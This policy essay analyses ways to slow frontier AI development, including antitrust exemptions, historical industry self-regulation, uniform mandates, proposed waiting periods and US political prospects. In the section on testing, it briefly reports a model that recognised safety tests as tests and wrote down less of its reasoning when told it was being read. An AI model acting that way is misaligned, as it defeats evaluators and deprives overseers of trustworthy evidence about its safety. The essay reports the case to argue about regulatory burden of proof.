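During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government took almost five months to arrange such an agreement. President Trump authorised agreements on medical supplies on 27 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published a draft on 19 May, and the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020) announced the Attorney General's finding on 17 August. The agreement allowed manufacturers and distributors to share information about shortages and future demand, and to cooperate in allocating scarce supplies, under a committee chaired by a FEMA official. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021) gives the agreement's term as five years. The agreement's effect on supplies is hard to separate from that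 of emergency purchases and new factories.

Approval took nearly five months, even though it was an emergency and few people opposed the purpose. An AI developer that releases a model every two months would have released two more in that time. Mondaq advises companies not to coordinate until the agreement is in force, so developers could not begin a joint slowdown while they waited without legal risk.

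The second Trump administration has used section 708 for two industries, both times to raise output. In June 2026 the president authorised agreements among munitions makers. A separate agreement lets nuclear-fuel companies plan capacity together, from mining uranium to recycling spent fuel. *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated Voluntary Agreement* (2026) reports that the Justice Department approved the nuclear-fuel agreement in April and plans to lead the monitoring.

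Section 708 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950, as Amended* is an awkward fit for a limit on AI training. Its heading refers to preparedness programmes and "expansion of production capacity and supply", and a training limit would not expand either. But the act counts preparing for emergencies as national defence. A president could find that AI agents able to attack power grids and hospitals pose a direct threat, and could treat a temporary limit as preparation for it. The Attorney General would still have to rule out less restrictive measures, such as joint testing. No new law would be necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, section 708 has no expiry date, unlike most of the act. The main obstacle is that the president would have to want the agreement.

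The oil companies' use of section 708 in the 1950s is a warning about what companies may ask for in return. Cullen O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020), written while he worked at OpenAI, recounts how Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951 and Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil. The US government needed the big oil companies to keep Europe supplied, while its antitrust officials were pursuing them as a cartel. President Truman allowed the companies to cooperate, over the objections of the Justice Department and the FTC.

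When the government later wanted the companies to join a consortium to produce Iranian oil, they insisted on antitrust immunity. Truman also reduced the cartel case from a criminal to a civil one, and the Justice Department dropped the rest of it in 1968. Europe got its oil, but the companies' importance to foreign policy made them much harder to prosecute.

### When officials approved of producing less

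The largest officially approved experiment in restraint came under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. Businesses in the Depression were cutting prices and wages to survive, and Congress let each industry write a "code of fair competition" to stop the cuts. Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, and firms that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. The first code limited cotton mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. A cap on the computing power each AI developer may use for training would work similarly.

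The National Recovery Administration supervised the codes, but trade associations wrote most of them and supplied many of the people who enforced them. Small firms complained that large ones had written the rules to suit themselves, and by 1934 many firms were ignoring the codes. Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, blame the codes and related labour policies for about 60 percent of the gap between actual output and its earlier trend. Other economists think the higher prices helped an economy suffering from deflation.

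The Supreme Court struck the act down in May 1935, partly because Congress had let the president and industry make law with too little guidance. A statute that let AI developers write their own training limits could face the same objection unless Congress set the standards. Some oil companies began buying up surplus petrol while their industry's code was in force, continued after the Court's decision, and later lost as defendants in the *Socony-Vacuum* case.

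The government asked for restraint again in the late 1950s, this time on grounds of national security. The Eisenhower administration thought the country relied too heavily on foreign oil and, as O'Keefe describes, asked oil companies to accept voluntary import quotas. The Justice Department worried about the antitrust implications. Some importers exceeded their quotas, and in 1959 the president made the limits compulsory. Of these cases, the voluntary quotas come closest to a government-backed agreement between AI companies to hold back, and they lasted about two years. The compulsory quotas lasted until 1973. They kept American oil prices above world prices and continued to protect domestic producers after much of the security argument no longer held.

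### Two industries that policed themselves

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the public and nearly ruined the plant's owner. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year, and every company that runs an American commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years and grade it against the industry's best practice. The chief executives learn how one another's plants scored at a closed annual meeting.

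Plants became much more reliable. In 1980 American reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by 2000 they produced 88 percent. Emergency shutdowns also became rare. INPO was only partly responsible, because federal rules also became stricter and better operators bought many of the weaker plants.

Operators had strong reasons to take INPO's grades seriously. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's (1994) study of the institute, takes its title from the operators' belief that a second serious accident at any plant could close them all. Their mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay if an accident at someone else's plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, up to well over $100 million per reactor.

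Even so, INPO needed the regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were failing, and the top executives soon left.

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. For its first decade, the programme relied on persuasion and companies' own reports, with no outside inspectors.

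King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 factories belonging to some 1,500 firms. They weighted the emissions each factory reported to the government by toxicity, then compared them with the level expected for a factory of its size and line of business. Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members' factories also improved more slowly than non-members'.

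Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. They found that members' plants produced about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Both studies rely on companies' own figures, and neither can show what the industry would have done without Responsible Care. King and Lenox's explanation is that, without penalties, a heavily polluting company could join to improve its reputation and change very little. The association later required certification by outside auditors.

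The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 relied on companies' own disclosures, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did at first. The White House Accord adds outside auditors, as the chemical industry eventually did.

### Agreements to hold safety back

American carmakers set up joint research on exhaust pollution in 1953, under pressure from Los Angeles officials over the city's smog. Two years later they agreed to share the resulting patents free of charge, an arrangement that on paper resembled the aircraft pool. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had also agreed not to compete on pollution controls and to install them only on a common date.

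California's law made such an agreement especially effective, because it required exhaust controls only after the state had approved at least two workable devices. In 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit controls before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then said they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the federal case in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The consent decree barred them from agreeing to delay such devices and required them to license their patents freely.

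An AI law that required safeguards only once they became available would have the same weakness if the developers did most of the research and agreed on when the safeguards were ready. California avoided this problem because its law also counted devices made by outside manufacturers.

The German carmakers' case began with legitimate cooperation too. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. In July 2021 the European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 they had also fixed the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills. They had assured one another that none would clean exhaust much beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW together €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The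 Commission did not object to their joint work on technical standards, such as a common design for the filler neck.

In both car cases the companies set an upper limit on safety, whereas INPO sets minimum standards that any operator may exceed. According to Clubic, a French technology site, Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks AI developers who agreed not to deploy safety measures could face a charge of fixing quality.

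An agreement to slow down AI would limit capability rather than safety, so it would not repeat the carmakers' offence. But it could if it required developers to test every model for exactly 60 days. A more careful company that wanted to test for 120 days would then be held back, like a carmaker with a cleaner engine. A minimum of 60 days would avoid this.

### Whether security concerns soften enforcement

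Developers who want permission to coordinate usually argue that AI is a matter of national security. O'Keefe collected eleven episodes from 1916 to 2015 in which security or foreign policy affected antitrust enforcement, and in seven of them those concerns conflicted with protecting competition. Enforcement favored security in all four conflicts between 1943 and 1972, but in only one of the three since then.

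During the Second World War, President Roosevelt suspended most antitrust enforcement from March 1942 to June 1945. About 25 cases were postponed at the request of the War and Navy departments and munitions companies. He also paused the time limits for prosecution, so companies could still be prosecuted later, and the Justice Department brought many cases against cartels after the war.

By the 1980s, national security arguments had become less effective at stopping antitrust cases. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its case against the telephone company AT&T because the military depended on its network, but President Reagan let the department break up the company. However, in 1984 Reagan halted a criminal investigation of transatlantic airlines to calm a dispute with Britain.

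Federal courts have also blocked mergers of defence suppliers. *National Security and Competition* (2024) cites three such decisions between 1981 and 1992. In one, the court blocked the merger even though it accepted that the merger might strengthen the national defence.

O'Keefe attributes the change partly to the view, dominant since the late 1970s, that antitrust law should protect consumers' economic interests and little else. He warns that his sample is small and that the trend could reverse if security became as pressing as it was in the mid-20th century. There have been signs of a reversal. In 2019 an appeals court suspended an order against the chip designer Qualcomm after the Justice Department and the Pentagon argued that the order would help China in 5G. According to PYMNTS, Gail Slater, who formerly headed the antitrust division, criticised the Trump administration for defending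 Hewlett Packard Enterprise's takeover of Juniper Networks with "fearmongering" about economic threats, and said that national champions are too often "national chokepoints".

Even a full return to wartime leniency might not help a slowdown. Security arguments helped companies in the past because the government wanted them to keep producing oil and munitions or running railways. Officials who see AI as a race with China would use the same arguments against a pause. O'Keefe found that the president took part in five of the seven conflicts, and Clubic reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said Trump would have the final word on any AI policy. An exemption on security grounds is therefore likely only if the president decides that a slowdown makes the country safer.

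Companies might also fear that a president who wants speed would use antitrust law to punish those that slow down. Trump has called the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies considerable, according to Clubic. O'Keefe found only one clear case in a century in which the government used antitrust enforcement for an unrelated security goal. In that case, officials revived a suit against the United Fruit Company after the United States backed a coup in Guatemala in 1954, partly to avoid appearing to serve the company's interests.

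### Where AI developers differ from nuclear operators

INPO succeeded because outsiders could penalize a weak member, through a regulator's order or a higher insurance premium, and because members were free to be safer than the rules required. The codes of 1933 and early Responsible Care left enforcement largely to the firms themselves. The aircraft pool lasted for decades after it was no longer needed because it didn't require renewal. The current version of section 708 avoids some of these faults because officials attend the meetings and the Attorney General reports on the results every year.

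An accident at one frontier AI developer could hurt all of them, as it could with nuclear operators. But most nuclear operators in 1979 had regional monopolies, whereas an AI company's customers can switch to a rival in a day. Safer plants also sold more electricity, so safety measures soon paid for themselves, while an AI developer that delays a model loses sales.

The nuclear industry had no foreign rival that gained when American plants closed for repairs. An AI agreement among American companies has to end, or bring in Chinese developers, before the national lead runs out. In the standard example the lead is nine months, less than half the usual two years between INPO's visits to a plant. A developer releasing a model every two months would release 12 between visits, so outside evaluators would have to work inside the company all the time.

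AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission either. Congress could create part of such a system, without limiting anyone's training, by requiring every frontier developer to contribute when one of them causes a disaster it cannot afford. Each company would then have a financial reason to care how carefully its rivals worked. The contributions could not cover a catastrophe that bankrupted all the companies.

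Scientists have paused research itself before, though they were not selling anything. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they replaced the pause with safety rules, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded.

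The biologists competed hard, but for discoveries and reputation. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the American work and could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules. No single investor or customer has comparable power over every frontier AI developer. Nvidia comes closest, but it would lose sales if it held them back.

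## Rules that bind every developer alike

A uniform mandate is a legal duty that falls on every frontier developer alike, so that none gains by skipping it. A legislature can impose the same duty on every AI developer in its territory on the same day, which no customer or investor can do. Companies that obey a uniform mandate need no antitrust exemption and do not have to rely on their rivals' promises.

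### Schelling's hockey players

The economist Thomas Schelling opened his 1973 article *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with the example of National Hockey League players, few of whom wore helmets even though they knew helmets prevented serious head injuries. One player explained that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and that everyone would wear one if the league required it.

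The head of an AI company can race while asking for a law that would slow him down, just as a player can go without a helmet and still vote for a rule that makes him wear one. A player who wears a helmet alone gives up a little vision, or a little respect, to opponents who don't, but nobody gains an advantage when both teams wear them. The AI employees who signed the open letter of July 2026, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

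A hockey helmet mainly protects its wearer, but much of the benefit of careful AI development goes to people outside the company. Some developers may therefore oppose a rule like the one hockey players wanted, and a legislature would have to impose it on them.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players, and the last player without one retired in 1997. That exemption put only the exempt players at risk. An AI law that exempted the companies already at the frontier would be useless, because those are the companies it has to slow.

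A law is also a commitment device, which binds an actor in advance to a choice it would otherwise be tempted to abandon. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted until the company rewrote its own policy, but a company cannot repeal a federal statute by itself, because repeal requires both houses of Congress and usually the president to agree.

### Coverage, bite and enforcement

A mandate would let American developers use the whole national lead for safety only if it covered every American developer ahead of the Chinese ones, including those that publish their models' parameters. If it missed one, the others could hold back only until that company passed them. Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, would cover developers with large research budgets as well as those with large revenues. The budget test matters because a well-funded newcomer may reach the frontier before it sells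 anything.

The rule also has to delay competitors by about the same amount of time, or it will change who is ahead. A fixed cost is a bigger burden for a smaller company. A $25 million annual testing programme equals 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training run, but 2.5 percent of a $1 billion research budget. A cap on computing power would most harm the company with the most chips. A waiting period delays everyone by the same number of days, though a company whose researchers depend heavily on AI loses more progress in that time.

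Finally, companies have to expect to lose more than they gain by breaking the rule. In the experimental game with a 30 percent risk of losing everything, a penalty above 26 points deters a player from being unsafe when its rival is safe. When the rival is unsafe, being unsafe earns 48 points and being safe earns 5, so the penalty has to exceed 43. A penalty of 30 would therefore work only if companies expected one another to obey, while a penalty of 50 would work even if they expected one another to break the rule. If the regulator caught only half the offenders, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

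### What existing laws require

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, following California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. He explains that Anthropic backed this approach at first because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers while creating pointless work.

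Legislators in both California and New York tried to restrict dangerous releases, but neither state gave officials the power to stop a model. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

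The fines are small too. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Companies probably fear bad publicity more than the fines, but they can satisfy a disclosure law without changing much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another.

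Disclosure rules can still help protect the national lead by giving companies a reason to secure their models. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it keeps outsiders and its own staff from stealing or altering unreleased models. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is the strictest AI security rule in force at the time of writing.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to test their models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The category includes any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer can show otherwise. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident", since a narrow definition would leave regulators unaware of most problems.

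Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion on Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Of these laws, only the EU's clearly lets officials block a release. But the order would apply only in Europe, and the developer could keep training and selling the model in America. The Commission could therefore delay European customers' access without slowing frontier development much.

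The American laws use up hardly any of the national lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates the cost of the rules at 1 to 2 percent of training costs. It starts from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, which it puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. It assumes that a large company would spend $25 million on the same work, which is a tenth of a percent or less of the $25 to $75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. Staff at AI companies suggested a figure ten times higher, and the blog adds another 1 percent for the rules it expects next, such as outside audits.

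### State law and federal law

Developers complain that they may have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Many want preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, with no federal rules to replace the state rules. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that Amodei called this "far too blunt". The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

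Anthropic's record since then is mixed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), notes that the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. About six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

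For testing and disclosure, a federal minimum that states can exceed is the better arrangement. If a state requires a stricter test before a model can be sold there, every company that sells there bears the same burden, wherever its offices are. Limits on research are different, because a state can most easily enforce them on work done inside its borders. If California alone made developers wait before using a new model in research, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have to wait at their California laboratories, while SpaceXAI could move the work to Texas. A single federal limit on research would therefore serve safety better than fifty state ones, if Congress set it high enough.

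### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. Outside experts would test the largest models, and the government could block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

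His November essay extends the proposal beyond the release of models to their training and use inside the company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies.

A risk assessment rule would require a company to assess a new frontier model's alignment, its security and people's ability to monitor it when the company begins training the model, begins using it internally and releases it. The company would also have to report serious incidents. The rule would cover the months in which developers use their best models privately, which current sales-based rules largely miss. thezvi supports the idea but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that would prevent Meta, xAI or even Anthropic from complying with an empty report.

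One rule would have government agencies or licensed private testers examine models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then stop a release, a training run or internal use.

A rule on embedded evaluators would require every frontier company to give outside examiners nearly the same access as employees. Amodei compares this to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks year-round.

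Under a speed limit on self-improvement, a company that trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Under safety thresholds, regulators would block the training or use of a model that passed a set level of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests that an agency such as CAISI set the levels, but proposes no figures himself.

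A developer whose models passed their tests could comply with the first three principles without slowing down much. Only the wait and the thresholds are meant to slow a company whose models have no known fault. Companies have also accepted the first three principles more readily, at least as voluntary measures.

### When a test proves nothing

A power to block unsafe models depends on tests that can identify them. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

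Astra would still have gone on sale under a law that requires officials to prove a model dangerous before they block it. A law like the one for new medicines, which requires the manufacturer to prove its product safe, would have kept Astra off the market because its test was inconclusive. Amodei compares AI with drugs and aircraft, but in June he wanted the government to act when it had determined that a model's risks were unacceptable, which puts much of the burden of proof on officials. The October draft would have made their task even harder.

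Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project oppose all model-by-model regulation. They argue that scientists do not know how to predict what a model will be able to do, so companies would continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which applies to any large advance whether or not a tester has found a problem.

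Regulators also need money and staff. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* says CAISI has $10 million, about twice Astral Codex Ten's estimate of METR's annual budget. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices chip exports, has about $50 million a year to fight chip smuggling, and that experts consider this too little. If a law let CAISI set thresholds but gave it no more money, it would probably end up copying the companies' own proposals. Congress could charge developers a fee for each examination, as it does with drug companies, but an agency funded by fees has a reason to please the companies that pay them.

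### What OpenAI and Sanders propose

OpenAI has also asked for national rules. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported its call for mandatory federal regulation three days before Amodei's first pacing essay. By 30 November the company was emphasising standards that companies agree among themselves. Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit superintelligence relies on such standards and gives the government no specific role, according to Diario TI. Amodei wrote the same day that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Amodei has the better case on this point, because a company that ignored OpenAI's limits would gain whatever the others gave up.

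Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compared merely slowing down to easing off the accelerator, rather than braking, as a car approaches a cliff.

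The bill would treat American developers alike, so none would lose its place to another, but the pause might last too long. Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI in 2023, and three years later Congress had still not passed comprehensive safety rules. A pause that depended on Congress passing such rules could easily last longer than a nine-month national lead, unless the threat of a continuing pause made Congress hurry or the United States reached an agreement with China in the meantime. Legislators would also have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a developer to know, before training a model, whether the law forbade it.

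### What a 75-day wait would cost

Suppose the leading company finishes training a new model on 1 January and its nearest rival finishes a comparable one on 1 March. If the law made only the leader wait 75 days, the midpoint of Amodei's range, the leader could start using its model to build the next one on 17 March, 16 days after its rival. If the law made both wait, the rival could not start until 15 May, and the leader would keep its two-month lead.

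Both companies would lose time to Chinese developers. With two generations of models a year, the waits add up to 150 days, or about five months of the nine-month national lead. That is more than 20 times the delay of less than a week that Astral Codex Ten's estimate implies for ordinary safety rules.

Five months is the most the wait could use in a year, because that figure assumes that all work on capabilities stops. In practice, researchers would continue with the previous model. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as without it, a company that waits 150 days loses

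150 × (1 − 1/k) days

of progress at its usual pace. The table gives the result for several values of k.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with working without it | Progress lost in a year | Share of a nine-month national lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 25 days | 9 percent |
| 2 times | 75 days | 27 percent |
| 5 times | 120 days | 44 percent |
| 10 times | 135 days | 49 percent |

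METR reported in November that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because of its use of its own AI, though the company withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. That suggests that AI help as a whole speeds up progress by a factor of about two. The gain from one model to the next is probably smaller, so the wait would now set developers back by perhaps one to two and a half months a year. The setback would grow as AI took over more of the research. The control rod is meant to work this way, with the wait restraining developers most when their progress depends most on the newest model.

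Similarly, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a mandatory 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days in total, a little over four months. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks a 60-day wait is much too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Congress could lengthen the wait, but that would use more of the national lead.

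The effect of a wait also depends on which models trigger it. Anthropic has released a new Opus about every two months. If each release started a 75-day wait, the waits would add up to 450 days a year, and the company's researchers could never use the latest model on capabilities. Amodei's wait would apply only to a much more capable model, but a developer could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. To prevent this, regulators could compare each new model with the last one that went through a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor. They would need a common measure of capability. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's perplexity scores as a step towards one, although a limit based on perplexity alone would miss improvements from later training.

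### Developers that the law does not reach

An American law would not slow Chinese developers. If they kept working at full speed and the wait delayed American developers by the full 150 days a year, the national lead would shrink from nine months to about four in the first year and disappear before the end of the second. With a delay of 25 days a year, the lead would hardly change. Amodei wants an agency to be able to extend the wait. Congress could also let the agency shorten it when Chinese models drew close, but every developer would then have a reason to exaggerate how close those models were.

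Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead while spending it. He supports three bills that would tighten control of chips and chipmaking equipment, and he favours limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip concerned. In November the department also issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. Members of both parties want to put stricter controls into the annual defence policy bill.

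Congress also has some power over foreign developers because it controls access to the American market. It could forbid the sale of any model whose developer had not met the same safety requirements, as the EU does. A Chinese company would then have to comply or give up its American customers. This would protect American developers from less careful competitors at home, but it would not slow Chinese research or stop Chinese companies from selling elsewhere.

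### Whether the leaders would write the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain enough influence over their regulator to make the rules serve them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through fear-mongering. The American Conservative makes a similar charge against Amodei's plan. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that incumbents will write the rules if the rules cover only laboratories that can afford large legal teams.

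The charge that regulation protects the leading companies is plausible for licences, audits and reports, whose partly fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. A company near the threshold might also stay below it to avoid these requirements. A required wait before using a much more capable model would instead help companies that are behind. A company six months behind the frontier would probably not have to wait, because its new models would not be much more capable than the best existing ones. It could use each new model immediately and gain up to five months a year on the leaders, until it caught up and had to follow the same rule.

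The record of Anthropic's lobbying suggests a different kind of capture, in which companies publicly ask for strict rules but help write weak ones. Bullock calls Amodei's essay "very good" but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. As a fair test, he suggests that someone write the strict bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic endorses it. Amodei has promised to make getting his principles passed one of his top priorities.

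Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. A president with the power to block models could use it against companies he disliked. Amodei did address this danger in June, when he proposed limiting the power to specific risks and called for safeguards against political favouritism. Congress could add a right to quick court review and a requirement to publish the reasons for each decision. A waiting period leaves officials less discretion than a power to block, because it applies automatically and requires a decision only to extend it.

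Sacks has also argued for leaving safety to product liability, which lets people injured by a product sue its maker. Amodei wants to keep liability but does not think it is enough, and thezvi agrees. For example, suing cannot undo the theft of a model.

### After the elections of November 2026

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party was preparing many bills on AI systems and data centres.

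Democrats have not settled how to handle such rules. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* describes Senator John Hickenlooper's campaign for a special committee, with outside evaluation of AI models among his priorities. Some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from their own committees. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has promised comprehensive legislation but has not said whether he supports a special committee.

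The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote. Trahan has been revising it to override only weaker state laws, require more incident reports, and make companies disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. Those revisions would bring it close to Amodei's first three principles, but Lau and colleagues do not mention a waiting period. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

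Losing Republican support would matter because President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He can veto a bill, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) notes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to send him a bill. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, including about 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including about 11 Republicans.

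A narrow bill could reach those numbers. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. A waiting period would be harder to pass than requirements for testing or incident reports, because it would openly slow American companies and Trump's supporters could present it as a gift to China.

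Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships, so states may act before Congress does. They could restore the limits on dangerous releases that California and New York dropped. Supporters of a federal law could attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. When Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, both houses overrode him within ten days.

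## Government direction and a single national project

A president could slow AI down and spend much of the national lead under existing law, because the federal executive has some power over every American developer and over the companies that supply them with chips and data centres. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used a single letter to take two of Anthropic's models off the market worldwide.

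### Powers the president already has

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president give companies orders, while section 708 covers voluntary agreements between them. The president can make a company fill contracts he considers necessary for national defence before any others, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Section 707 protects a company from damages claims over what it does to comply, so an order to hold back would carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement to do so.

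Title I of the Defense Production Act is better suited to building a government project than to slowing all developers down. The president could order Nvidia to deliver chips to one developer first, or order Amazon and Microsoft to reserve their data centres for it, and the other developers would have to train on what was left. But nothing in Title I clearly lets him forbid training. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Congress also has to renew Title I from time to time. President Biden's October 2023 order used a milder part of the act to require developers to report on the training of very large models. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

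A president cannot simply seize the companies either. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it.

The government could probably influence training itself most strongly through chip and cloud suppliers. Developers rent much of their computing power from a few large companies, so an order to those companies could slow a developer that refused to cooperate. Informal pressure might be enough, because chipmakers need licences to sell their best products to China and cloud companies want federal contracts. The government has also bargained with individual firms, and in August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. Officials could just as easily use this influence to send more chips to the fastest developer.

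The government can also use its purchasing to put pressure on AI companies. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that discourages defence contractors from using its products. Amodei said officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove these safeguards.

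### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A White House official later told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the order bars mandatory licensing of AI models.

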